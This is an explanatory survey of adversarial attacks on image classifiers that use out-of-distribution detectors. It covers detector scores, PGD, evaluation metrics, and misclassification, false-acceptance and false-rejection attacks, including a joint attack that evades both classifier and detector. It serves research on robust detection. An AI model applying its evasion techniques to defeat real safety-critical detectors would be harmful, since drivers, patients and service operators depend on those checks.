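# Attacks on a classifier with an out-of-distribution detector: misclassification, false acceptance and false rejection

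## What is a classifier with an out-of-distribution detector, and which mistakes can it make?

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has ten classes, including airplane, bird and truck. It has no output for anything else, so it also assigns a photograph of a mountain to one of the ten. Its confidence in that answer is a weak safeguard, because neural networks can produce arbitrarily high confidence on inputs far from their training data (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020, *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*).

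Developers therefore often add an out-of-distribution detector, which estimates whether each input is familiar enough to classify and rejects those that are not. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, give the example of a model that recognises certain skin lesions. In a clinic, it will also receive images of other skin conditions and images with no lesion. A detector lets the system decline to answer, but it also adds ways for the system to fail, and an attacker can choose which component to target.

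We call the classifier f and the detector g. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the distribution and classes on which the developers trained f, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. For image classifiers, whether an input is ID usually depends on its class. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark of detectors, counts a blurry photograph of a dog as ID for a classifier that has a dog class, because the right answer is still "dog". An attack that changes a picture too little to alter what it shows therefore doesn't change whether the picture is ID or OOD.

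### From input to decision

The system handles each input in four steps.

1. An input x arrives and passes through the network.
2. The detector computes a familiarity score s(x), which is high for familiar inputs.
3. It compares the score with a threshold τ and accepts x if s(x) ≥ τ.
4. An accepted input gets the label f(x). A rejected input gets no label and goes to a fallback.

The fallback for rejected inputs depends on the application. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) mentions a conservative policy or a human's judgment, and gives self-driving cars and medical diagnosis as the cases where this matters most. The detector does not change the classifier's prediction on inputs it accepts. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017), for example,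 the unmodified classifier processes the original image once the detector has accepted it.

Liu and colleagues set the threshold τ using only ID data, because nobody knows in advance which unfamiliar inputs will turn up. They choose τ so that the detector accepts a high fraction of ID inputs. This fraction is usually 95%, which means the system rejects one valid input in twenty even when nobody is attacking it.

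### Four common scores

The last layer of a classifier with K classes produces K numbers, the logits z₁ to z_K. The largest logit determines the label. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The oldest of the four scores is the maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, introduced as a baseline:

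$$s_{\text{softmax}}(x) = \max_i p_i$$

It treats low confidence as a sign of unfamiliarity. The trouble is that confidence can be low for other reasons. ImageNet-1K, a dataset with a thousand classes, has many that look alike, and a classifier may spread its probability over several of them when the image is perfectly familiar and only the exact class is hard to tell. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues therefore proposed the maximum logit, taken before the softmax divides everything by a common sum:

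$$s_{\text{logit}}(x) = \max_i z_i$$

The energy score of Liu and colleagues uses all the logits. T is a temperature, often 1, and the sign here makes a high value mean familiar:

$$s_{\text{energy}}(x) = T \log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{z_i/T}$$

The three scores are closely related. With T = 1, the logarithm of the softmax score equals the maximum logit minus the energy score. Both of these terms tend to be higher on familiar inputs, so the subtraction removes part of the signal. Liu and colleagues give an example with two images given to a CIFAR-10 classifier, one from CIFAR-10 and one from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The softmax scores are 1.0 and 0.99, which no sensible threshold would separate, while the energy scores are 11.19 and 7.11.

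The Mahalanobis score works one layer earlier. Let h(x) be the network's features, the vector that it computes just before the logits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector μ_c of each class and one covariance matrix Σ for all classes from the training data, and then measure how far a new input lies from the nearest class mean:

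$$s_{\text{Mahalanobis}}(x) = \max_c \; -(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c)$$

The inverse covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training data vary little. The full detector adds up these scores from several layers, using weights learned by a small logistic regression.

Many attack papers also test Liang and colleagues' ODIN, which modifies the softmax score in two ways. It uses a high temperature, often 1,000, and before scoring each input, it changes the input slightly in the direction that raises its score. This change tends to raise the scores of familiar images more than those of unfamiliar ones, which widens the gap between them.

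### Shared weights

*SABRE* (2026) sorts the common detectors into those that use the classifier's response and those that use the geometry of its features, and both kinds attach to an already trained network. The detector is then mostly a formula applied to numbers that the classifier computes anyway, so a diagram that places it in front of the classifier is a little misleading. For the first three scores above, the label and the score are both functions of the same K logits. A change to the pixels that changes the logits can therefore change both at once, and anyone who can compute gradients through f can also compute them through s.

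A detector can instead use a separate model, for example a generative one that estimates how likely an image is under the training distribution. Using a separate model does not guarantee good detection, however. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) observed in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* that advanced generative models trained on CIFAR-10 may assign higher likelihood to SVHN's images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images.

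### The five outcomes

*Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the detector's errors with a car that reads traffic signs. A stop sign is ID for the car's classifier, and a mailbox is OOD. The table extends this example to every case.

| Input | Detector | Label | Outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | accepts | right | correct classification | The stop sign gets the label "stop sign" |
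| ID | accepts | wrong | misclassification | The stop sign gets the label "speed limit" |
| ID | rejects | none | false rejection | The stop sign goes to the fallback, and the car may not stop |
| OOD | rejects | none | correct rejection | The mailbox gets no label |
| OOD | accepts | always wrong | false acceptance | The mailbox gets the label "stop sign", and the car brakes for it |

A more accurate classifier cannot correct a false acceptance, because none of its labels fits a mailbox. The harm from a false rejection varies more, depending on the fallback and on the label the classifier would have given. If it would have labeled the stop sign a speed limit, the rejection was useful. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the softmax score for detecting both misclassified inputs and OOD inputs. A count of rejected ID inputs does not separate useful rejections from harmful ones.

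### Adversarial perturbations

All these errors happen without any ill will. An attacker makes them happen on purpose, typically by adding to the input a perturbation δ so small that a person would see no difference. Most of the research concerns images, and most of it caps the change to each pixel value:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The left side is the largest change to any single value, and ε is the perturbation budget. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so ε = 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8. Chen and colleagues use 1/255 by default, which allows a change of at most 1. This limit is a convenient proxy for whether the image looks the same, but it doesn't cover rotations, stickers or other changes an attacker might make to a real stop sign.

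Attackers also differ in what they know. With white-box access, they have the model's weights and can compute exactly how the output responds to each pixel. With black-box access, they don't have the weights, so they either query the system and observe its answers, or build the attack on a substitute model and hope it transfers to the real one. White-box attacks can be much more effective. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks kept 46% accuracy against the strongest white-box attack tested and 64% against transferred attacks.

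Their paper also made projected gradient descent (PGD) the usual way to search for a perturbation, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark attack. For an image x with true label y, and a loss L that is high when the classifier is wrong, one step of PGD is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x} L(f(x^{t}), y)\right)\right)$$

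The attack starts at x or at a random point within the budget. The gradient shows whether raising each pixel value would increase the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so every value moves up or down by the same step size α. The projection Π then moves any value outside the budget or the valid pixel range back inside. For example, with a budget of 8 and a step size of 2, a pixel value of 100 reaches 108 after four steps if the gradient keeps pointing up, and each later step is projected back to 108. The attack repeats this a fixed number of times, 10 in the main experiments of Chen and colleagues, and may restart from other random points.

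In this procedure, L can be the familiarity score instead of the classifier's loss. The attacker then targets the detector, raising the score to get an input accepted or lowering it to get the input rejected. For this reason, the survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024) treats the two detector errors and misclassification as separate targets.

PGD can fail to find a harmful perturbation that exists, whether it targets the classification loss or the detector's score. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that other attacks relying on gradients alone would do little better. Their evidence comes from the classification loss of networks for CIFAR-10 and MNIST (handwritten digits), so it may not apply to a detector's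 score.

### Robust accuracy, AUROC and FPR95

Robust accuracy measures the classifier and is normally computed without the detector. It is the share of in-distribution (ID) inputs that the classifier still labels correctly when each carries the worst perturbation the attack could find. The attack may miss perturbations that would cause an error, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one.

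The detector has two common measures. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input:

$$\text{AUROC} = P\left(s(x_{\text{ID}}) > s(x_{\text{OOD}})\right)$$

Suppose three ID images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two OOD images score 0.7 and 0.5. Of the six pairs of one ID and one OOD image, only the pair of 0.6 and 0.7 is in the wrong order, so the AUROC, which is calculated without a threshold, is 5/6, or about 0.83. A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5. An AUROC of 0 means that every OOD input scores higher than every ID input, which hardly ever happens with ordinary data but can happen under attack.

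FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when τ is set so that it accepts 95% of ID inputs. The same τ can give very different results on different OOD data. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues ran ODIN on a CIFAR-10 classifier with τ set this way. ODIN accepted 4.3% of images from Tiny ImageNet (a cut-down ImageNet), 11.4% from LSUN (photographs of scenes) and 50.9% from SVHN.

### Near-OOD and far-OOD

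Results depend heavily on the unfamiliar data, so benchmarks sort their OOD test sets into two groups. Near-OOD images resemble the training data but show other classes. Far-OOD images differ in content and usually in style. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues count CIFAR-100 (similar photographs from a hundred other classes) and Tiny ImageNet as near-OOD, and digits, house numbers, textures and scenes as far-OOD. For the thousand classes of ImageNet-1K, they found similarity of meaning too ambiguous to use, so they grouped the test sets by how difficult they are for detectors.

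These are their AUROC values for the four scores, with no attack:

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Maximum logit | 0.875 | 0.911 | 0.765 | 0.896 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |

The three logit-based scores perform similarly, as their formulas would suggest. On CIFAR-100, the softmax score did slightly worse on the far group (0.778) than on the near group (0.803), so far images are not always easier to detect. The Mahalanobis score did poorly on ImageNet-1K, but on the newer benchmark of *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a score from the Mahalanobis family was the best of 21 detectors, or within 2.3 points of the best, for every network tested. The lowest FPR95 for any combination of network and detector on that benchmark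 was 64.4%, so even without an attack, the detectors accepted most of its hard unfamiliar images.

Some of the measured error comes from the test sets. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images that overlapped with CIFAR. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, cleaning 11 OOD datasets cut the average FPR95 from 22.6% to 12.2%. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) warns that when a near-OOD test relabels one of the classifier's training classes as "OOD", the score reflects contamination rather than the detector's quality.

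### Which class is "positive"?

FPR stands for false positive rate, but papers differ on which inputs count as positive. Liang and colleagues, Lee and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues count ID inputs as positive. Zhang and colleagues count OOD inputs as positive, as do Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich in their paper on outlier exposure, a method that trains the model to make low-confidence predictions on an auxiliary set of OOD examples.

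| Positive class | A "false positive" is | "FPR95" is |
|---|---|---|
| ID | a false acceptance | the share of OOD inputs accepted when 95% of ID inputs are accepted |
| OOD | a false rejection | the share of ID inputs rejected when 95% of OOD inputs are rejected |

AUROC is the same whether ID or OOD is the positive class, provided the sign of the score flips along with the class, but FPR95 depends on the choice. Suppose a detector gives 90 of 100 ID images a score of 0.9 and the other ten 0.1, and gives all 100 OOD images 0.5. If ID is the positive class, τ has to drop to 0.1 to accept 95 of the ID images. Every OOD image is then accepted too, so the FPR95 is 100%. If OOD is the positive class, τ has to rise just above 0.5 to reject 95 of the OOD images. Ten ID images are then rejected too, so the FPR95 is 10%. The AUROC is 0.9 in both cases.

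Published FPR95 figures are easy to confuse because papers differ on whether ID or OOD is the positive class. For the softmax score on CIFAR-10, Liang and colleagues report an FPR95 of 34.7% against cropped Tiny ImageNet images, and the outlier exposure paper reports 34.9% averaged over several OOD sets. The numbers are nearly the same, but they measure opposite errors. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) found papers that cite one another while switching between the conventions without explanation, and Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found some that never state which one they use. The terms "false acceptance" and "false rejection" avoid this problem. With ID as the positive class, FPR95 always measures false acceptance.

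## How does an attack on the classifier differ from an attack on the detector?

An attack on the classifier perturbs an input to change its predicted label, while an attack on the detector perturbs it to move its familiarity score across the threshold, in either direction. Karunanayake and colleagues show all three attacks in one diagram: the perturbation δ₁ makes an OOD input pass as ID, δ₂ makes an ID input pass as OOD, and δ₃ makes the classifier give the wrong class. *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025), a paper about training detectors to resist attack, uses the notation OOD→ID for false acceptance and ID→OOD for false rejection.

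### Three objectives

All three attackers choose a perturbation δ within a budget ε. A misclassification attack starts from an ID input x with true label y and maximises the classification loss:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f(x+\delta), y)$$

A false-acceptance attack starts from an OOD input and maximises the score. It succeeds if the score reaches the threshold:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} s(x+\delta) \ge \tau$$

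A false-rejection attack starts from an ID input and minimises the score. It succeeds if the score falls below the threshold:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} s(x+\delta) < \tau$$

*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) also defines the detector attacks as maximising and minimising the score. Lyons Keenan and colleagues, whose score has the opposite sign (high means unfamiliar), require only some δ within the budget that puts the score on the wrong side of τ. The two definitions agree if the search finds the true maximum or minimum, which PGD doesn't guarantee.

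PGD follows the gradient of L for misclassification, of s for false acceptance and of −s for false rejection. Switching between them is roughly a one-line change in code, but the results differ a lot. The misclassification attack doesn't use the score, so the detector may reject the inputs it produces. The detector attacks don't need a label, so they can be run on OOD inputs such as a mailbox, for which L(f(x), y) is undefined because it has no correct class among the traffic signs.

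An attacker who wants the complete system to output a wrong label has to raise L while keeping s(x+δ) ≥ τ, because the system outputs no label for a rejected input. This constraint makes the problem harder than the one in the first formula.

### An example with three classes

Suppose a classifier has classes A, B and C, and its detector accepts an input when the maximum softmax probability is at least 0.8. An ID input of class A has logits (4, 1, 0), and an OOD input has logits (1, 0.8, 0.5).

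| Attack | Logits before | Confidence before | Logits after | Confidence after | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | (4, 1, 0) | 0.94 | (1, 4, 0) | 0.94 | accepted with the wrong label, B |
| False rejection | (4, 1, 0) | 0.94 | (2, 1.5, 1) | 0.51 | rejected, although A still leads |
| False acceptance | (1, 0.8, 0.5) | 0.41 | (4, 1, 0) | 0.94 | accepted with the label A |

The misclassification attack swaps the two largest logits. The softmax score doesn't depend on which class has the largest logit, so it stays at 0.94 and the detector accepts the input.

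The false-rejection attack doesn't change the predicted label, so the classifier, tested without its detector, would still be correct on this input. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability of the true class. It rises from 0.07 to 3.07 under the misclassification attack but only to 0.68 under the false-rejection attack.

The input produced by the false-acceptance attack has exactly the same logits as a genuine A, so any score computed from the logits alone would be the same for both. A score that uses the features might differ, since different features can produce the same logits.

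The example changes the logits directly, whereas an attacker changes pixels. Whether a given perturbation budget allows logit changes this large depends on the network, and only experiments can determine it.

### Where the gradients part

With the softmax score, attacks that aim for misclassification and false rejection start out the same. While the classifier gives the right label, the score is p_y and the loss is −log p_y, so any change that raises the loss lowers the score. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so both attacks take identical steps if they have the same starting point and step size.

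The misclassification and false-rejection attacks diverge once another class becomes the most probable. The misclassification attack keeps lowering p_y, which lets the wrong class's probability grow, and the detector's score rises again. The false-rejection attack instead lowers the probability of the new top class, so the score stays low.

In the example, the straight line from (4, 1, 0) to (1, 4, 0) passes through (2.5, 2.5, 0), where the confidence is 0.48. The detector rejects the input along about the middle half of that line. More generally, when two classes tie for the highest probability, each has at most 0.5, so a softmax threshold above 0.5 rejects every input on the boundary between two classes. A misclassification attack that stops as soon as the label changes is therefore rejected, but one that continues past the boundary can produce a wrong label with high confidence.

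Other scores, such as the energy score, behave differently on the same line. With T = 1, the energy score is 4.07 at both ends and 3.23 in the middle. It is 2.68 at (2, 1.5, 1) and 1.89 for the unmodified OOD input. A detector with an energy threshold of 3 would therefore accept every point on the line but reject the other two inputs.

False acceptance also overlaps with an attack on the classifier, namely the targeted kind, which aims for a class T of the attacker's choice. Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, define an adversarial OOD example as a perturbed OOD input that aims for the label T. Their definition doesn't mention a detector at all. One of the two losses that they minimise is

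$$\max\left(\max_{i \ne T} z_i - z_T,\; -\kappa\right)$$

The inner difference is negative when T leads, and κ sets how large that lead must be for the attack to succeed. The OOD input in the example is already labeled A by a margin of 0.2, so with κ = 0 an attacker aiming for A would have nothing to change, and the detector would still reject the input. With κ = 3, the attack continues until A leads by 3, as it does at (4, 1, 0).

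High confidence in T means a high softmax score, so this attack gets past a softmax detector without using s as its objective. It is less reliable against a detector that uses a Mahalanobis score, because an input can get a confident label while its features remain far from every class mean.

### Matching the objective to the detector

Attackers often optimise a smooth substitute for s. Against softmax-based detectors, Chen and colleagues push the class probabilities of an ID input towards the uniform distribution, 1/K for each class. For an OOD input, they minimise the entropy of the probabilities, which concentrates them on few classes. Against the Mahalanobis detector, they attack the output of its logistic regression.

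Lyons Keenan and colleagues do the same for two detectors with unusual designs. ATOM's classifier has an extra class for unfamiliar inputs, so the attack raises or lowers the probability of that class. ATD has a separate discriminator network that estimates whether an input is ID, so the attack targets the discriminator's output.

An attack with the wrong objective can make a detector look more robust than it is. Lyons Keenan and colleagues warn of this for relative Mahalanobis distance, a variant of the Mahalanobis score, because an attack that makes the class probabilities more or less uniform may not change this score much. In their test, such an attack still reduced the AUROC significantly, so they did not build a better one.

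### What each attacker wants

Lyons Keenan and colleagues use a self-driving car to show how the aims of the two detector attacks differ. In a false-acceptance attack, the adversary alters the camera images so that dense fog or heavy snow passes for ordinary driving conditions, and the car doesn't slow down. In a false-rejection attack, the adversary makes a clear road look anomalous, and the car slows down or changes its route for no reason. (The fog example assumes a detector that is supposed to flag unusual conditions as well as unfamiliar classes.)

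A false-rejection attacker wants to trigger the system's fallback, whatever the label. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car that rejects a perturbed "speed limit 60" sign. The car may be unable to choose a response and may need a human to adjust the speed. The attacker has then denied the service and created work for someone without causing a wrong label.

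An attacker seeking false acceptance may care a lot about which label the classifier assigns. Sehwag and colleagues attacked a traffic-sign classifier using modified versions of custom signs and logos, kinds of images that were absent from its training data. They also made a commercial content moderation service classify harmless images as objectionable with high confidence. They describe this as a denial-of-service attack, so an attacker can make a system unusable without causing false rejections.

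Unmodified OOD inputs work poorly for such attackers because the classifier usually gives them low confidence, which a detector can catch, and the attacker can't control which label they receive.

### What each attacker needs to know

A white-box misclassification attack requires the classifier's weights and the true label. An attack on the detector requires the formula for the score s and everything that goes into it, which for the Mahalanobis score includes the class means and the covariance matrix from the training data.

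The gradient of the detector's score s doesn't depend on the threshold τ, so an attacker who doesn't know τ can still push the score as far as the budget allows. Knowing τ mainly helps the attacker decide when to stop. It is more useful to an attacker who wants a wrong label accepted, because that attack has to trade off the classification loss against the score.

An attacker may also know only one of the two components. *When Not to Classify* (2017) describes an attacker who has white-box access to the classifier f but knows nothing about any detector. Earlier work misleadingly called this case "zero knowledge". If the detector relies on a standard score computed from f, the attacker could guess which score it uses and attack that.

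An attacker may also need only query access. Sehwag and colleagues did not have the moderation service's weights, so they estimated gradients from how the returned class probabilities changed with small changes to the image. Anyone who receives those probabilities can also read off the maximum softmax score.

### How the distinction emerged

Much early work on adversarial examples attacked classifiers that had no detector. *When Not to Classify* pointed out that several attacks of the time assumed a classifier that must choose one of its K classes and can't reject an input. Under that assumption, misclassification is the only possible error.

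Sehwag and colleagues took the same kind of attack and changed its starting point to OOD inputs, and described themselves as the first to examine such examples rigorously. Other early papers on the robustness of OOD detectors also concentrated on perturbed OOD inputs. Chen and colleagues then added ID inputs that an attacker perturbs until the detector rejects them, and said that to their knowledge they were the first to consider these. Their measure of detection error includes both attacks:

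$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{ID}} \max_{\delta} \mathbf{1}[s(x+\delta) < \tau] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{OOD}} \max_{\delta} \mathbf{1}[s(x+\delta) \ge \tau]\right)$$

The symbol **1** equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The formula averages the false-rejection and false-acceptance rates when each input has its own worst perturbation.

The terminology is unsettled. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) call the definition of robustness in this field ambiguous and separate attacks on the classifier from attacks on the detector. Karunanayake and colleagues use "robust OOD detection" for resistance to attacks on the detector, and "unified robustness" for methods that handle both attacks on the classifier and unperturbed OOD inputs. A method can therefore have unified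 robustness even if its detector has never been tested against attacks.

A detector's robustness can also depend on the direction of the attack. ODIN raises the classifier's confidence on each input before scoring it, while a newer detector called PRO lowers that confidence. Stoica and colleagues report that detectors of this kind resist attacks in one direction but remain vulnerable in the other. A claim that a detector is robust is therefore of little use unless it specifies the direction of attack.

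### The assumption that membership doesn't change

All three definitions assume that a small perturbation changes neither the true class of an input nor whether it is ID. Without this assumption, we could not tell which decisions under attack are errors. Chen and colleagues define Ω(x) as the set of perturbations that preserve the meaning of x, and state explicitly that x and x + δ are both ID or both OOD for any δ in Ω(x). In their experiments, they use the set of all perturbations within the budget as a proxy for Ω(x).

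This proxy can fail when the budget is large. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered MNIST digits within a fixed budget, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and asked people to label the results. An alteration succeeded if more than 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit.

| Budget | Altered by an algorithm | Altered by hand |
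|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

They also tested a network that is mathematically guaranteed to keep the correct original label for 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. On the hand-made images, it agreed with the human labellers only 12% of the time, because it kept the original label as guaranteed, and that label was often no longer correct.

The same problem could affect the detector. A digit classifier's detector should accept a letter that a perturbation has turned into a readable digit, and reject a digit that a perturbation has made unreadable. Tramèr and colleagues include a "garbage class" for unreadable images in their definition of the true label, but their experiment counted only changes from one digit to another.

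The MNIST result doesn't undermine experiments with much smaller budgets. A change of 0.3 is about 76 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, nearly ten times the 8 steps that Lyons Keenan and colleagues use on CIFAR-10. MNIST images are also simple enough that a few strokes can change the digit. The assumption is most doubtful for large budgets and for images that were already ambiguous.

Sehwag and colleagues give further reasons for applying the budget to OOD inputs, even though an attacker can start from any OOD image. They argue that limiting the changes preserves the content the attacker cares about, such as a logo or a harmless photograph, and measures how close successful attacks are to ordinary OOD inputs. They note that an attacker who starts from random noise, which has no content to preserve, could exceed the limit and succeed more often.

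The assumption also depends on defining ID by class. If "in-distribution" instead means "likely under the training distribution", a perturbed ID input may no longer be ID, since adversarial examples might never arise in natural data, as Tramèr and colleagues note. Karunanayake and colleagues classify adversarial perturbations as a covariate shift, which changes how an input looks but not its class, and place them closest to ordinary ID data.

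Even if a perturbed input is still ID, rejecting it may not always be a mistake. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues let the cost of a rejection depend on the size r of the perturbation. One of their cost functions is

$$\ell(r) = \left(1 - \frac{r}{\varepsilon}\right)^t$$

With t = 1, the penalty for rejecting an image is 1 if the image is unmodified, 0.5 if it has half the maximum perturbation, and 0 if it has the maximum perturbation. The rationale is that a good classifier should handle slight changes, while rejection may be the best response to a heavily altered image.

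They object to earlier studies that never counted rejecting a perturbed ID input as an error. By that standard, a method called CCAT had 75.5% robust accuracy on MNIST under perturbations of up to 0.4. But for 99.3% of the test images, a perturbation of 0.02 or less could make it reject the image. An evaluation that ignores these errors cannot measure false-rejection attacks.

Some studies count accepting an attacked ID image as the error. Lorenz and colleagues repeat the assumption that membership doesn't change, yet grade 16 detectors on separating images that fool the classifier from ordinary ID images. In *TriScore*, Gursoy and Mansard (2026) also treat such images as a shift that the detector should flag. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, a detector that flags them makes a false rejection.

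## Does an attack on the classifier also trigger the detector, and should it?

An out-of-distribution detector could protect against misclassification attacks as a side effect. If a perturbation that makes the classifier mislabel an image also made the image look unfamiliar, the detector would reject it and the system would not output the wrong label. Whether this happens depends on how far the attack goes and which score the detector uses. Researchers also disagree about whether a detector should reject such images.

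### Each attack tested on both components

*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) reports attacks on the classifier and attacks on the detector for two systems, measuring both components each time. The first, OSAD, is a classifier trained to resist attacks, and its developers had tested its detector only with attacks on the classifier. The second, ATD, uses a discriminator network that works on the features of a robustly trained network. The ID images came from CIFAR-10, and the attacks used PGD with a budget of 8/255.

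| System | Measure | Attack on the classifier | Attack on the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSAD | Accuracy | 0.419 | 0.777 |
| OSAD | AUROC | 0.813 | 0.544 |
| ATD | Accuracy | 0.622 | 0.847 |
| ATD | AUROC | 0.918 | 0.837 |

Without an attack, the AUROC was 0.827 for OSAD and 0.943 for ATD. The attack on the classifier barely changed either figure, although OSAD then labelled only 41.9% of the images correctly. The attack on the detector brought OSAD's AUROC close to chance, yet the classifier still labelled 77.7% of those images correctly. Azizmalayeri and colleagues conclude that each attack is much more effective on its own target, so an evaluation of a detector has to attack the detector.

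The detector attack in this test is a false-rejection attack. Its AUROC values, 0.544 and 0.837, match the paper's results for attacks on ID images alone, so the OOD images were unmodified. The test therefore doesn't cover false acceptance.

AUROC can stay nearly constant even when the attack changes the scores of individual images. The attack can lower some scores and raise others, depending on how far past the class boundary each image ends up. These changes can partly cancel out because AUROC averages over all ID images, mislabelled or not. The share of mislabelled images that the detector accepts would be more informative, but the cross-test doesn't include it.

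### Stopping at the boundary or going past it

A softmax detector with a threshold above 0.5 rejects every image on the boundary between two classes, and the threshold also determines how wide the rejected band around that boundary is. Suppose only two classes, A and B, have any appreciable probability, and let m be the logit of A minus the logit of B. The detector accepts the image if

$$|m| \ge \log\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$$

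With τ = 0.8, the right side is 1.39. The label of a class A image with m = 3 changes to B when m falls below 0, but the system outputs B only when m reaches −1.39. If m falls in proportion to the size of the perturbation, getting the wrong label accepted takes a perturbation 46% larger than just changing the label.

An attack that minimizes the change to the image therefore ends inside the band, whereas PGD uses all its steps and often ends well beyond it. The detector would reject some of PGD's intermediate images, but this doesn't help the defender, because a white-box attacker computes them privately and submits only the final image.

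The argument also requires τ to be above 0.5, which is not guaranteed. If the classifier is often unsure between similar classes, τ may have to be set to, for example, 0.4 to accept 95% of clean ID images. The detector then accepts an image on which two classes tie at 0.45.

Lorenz and colleagues tested detectors against both kinds of attack. Their minimal attack was DeepFool, which treats the nearest class boundary as flat and looks for the shortest step across it. PGD had a budget of 8/255 on the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on ImageNet-1K. AUROC is the probability that a random clean image scores higher than a random attacked one, so a value below 0.5 means attacked images tend to look more familiar than clean ones.

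| Score | Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | DeepFool | 0.869 | 0.659 | 0.608 |
| Softmax | PGD | 0.436 | 0.270 | 0.041 |
| Energy | DeepFool | 0.847 | 0.654 | 0.638 |
| Energy | PGD | 0.396 | 0.245 | 0.001 |
| Mahalanobis | DeepFool | 0.796 | 0.525 | 0.492 |
| Mahalanobis | PGD | 0.845 | 0.842 | above 0.999 |

The softmax results fit the boundary argument. Images attacked with DeepFool tended to score lower than clean ones, while images attacked with PGD tended to score higher. On ImageNet-1K, a PGD-attacked image had a higher softmax score than a clean image in about 96% of pairs. The energy score followed the same pattern.

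The Mahalanobis score did the opposite on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, where it detected PGD but did little or no better than chance against DeepFool. A likely explanation is that PGD moves the features a long way, to a region far from every class mean where the wrong class has a very large logit, while DeepFool's small step across the decision boundary leaves them close to where they started.

An attack on the classifier sometimes triggers the detector, but neither attack in this comparison accounted for the detector. The near-perfect Mahalanobis result on ImageNet-1K applies to PGD run on the classification loss alone. An attacker who knows about the Mahalanobis score can include it in the attack's objective.

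### Attacking the classifier and the detector together

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, did this for ten detectors from seven papers. The detectors were designed to recognise adversarial images rather than OOD images, but some work much like OOD detectors. One estimates how densely the training images of the predicted class surround a new image in the network's last hidden layer. It uses this estimate as a familiarity score and rejects images that score low.

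Against this detector, they minimised a sum of three terms:

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\left(\ell(x+\delta) + \max(s_0 - s(x+\delta),\, 0)\right)$$

The first term keeps the perturbation small, measured by its Euclidean length rather than the largest change to a pixel. The attack has no fixed budget, so it returns the smallest perturbation it could find. The second term, ℓ, is the logit loss that Sehwag and colleagues later used on OOD inputs. It falls as the logit of the attacker's chosen class rises relative to the others. The third term penalizes a low familiarity score s, which is the logarithm of the estimated density. The penalty disappears once s exceeds s₀, the median score of the training images. The constant c sets the balance between keeping the perturbation small and making the attack succeed.

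The attack first found an image that the classifier mislabeled, which the detector usually caught. It then started from that image and raised the image's score.

If the detector is itself a neural network, an attacker can build a single function with one output for each class and one more for "rejected". The extra output is the largest exactly when the detector rejects the image. An ordinary targeted attack on this function then produces images that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts.

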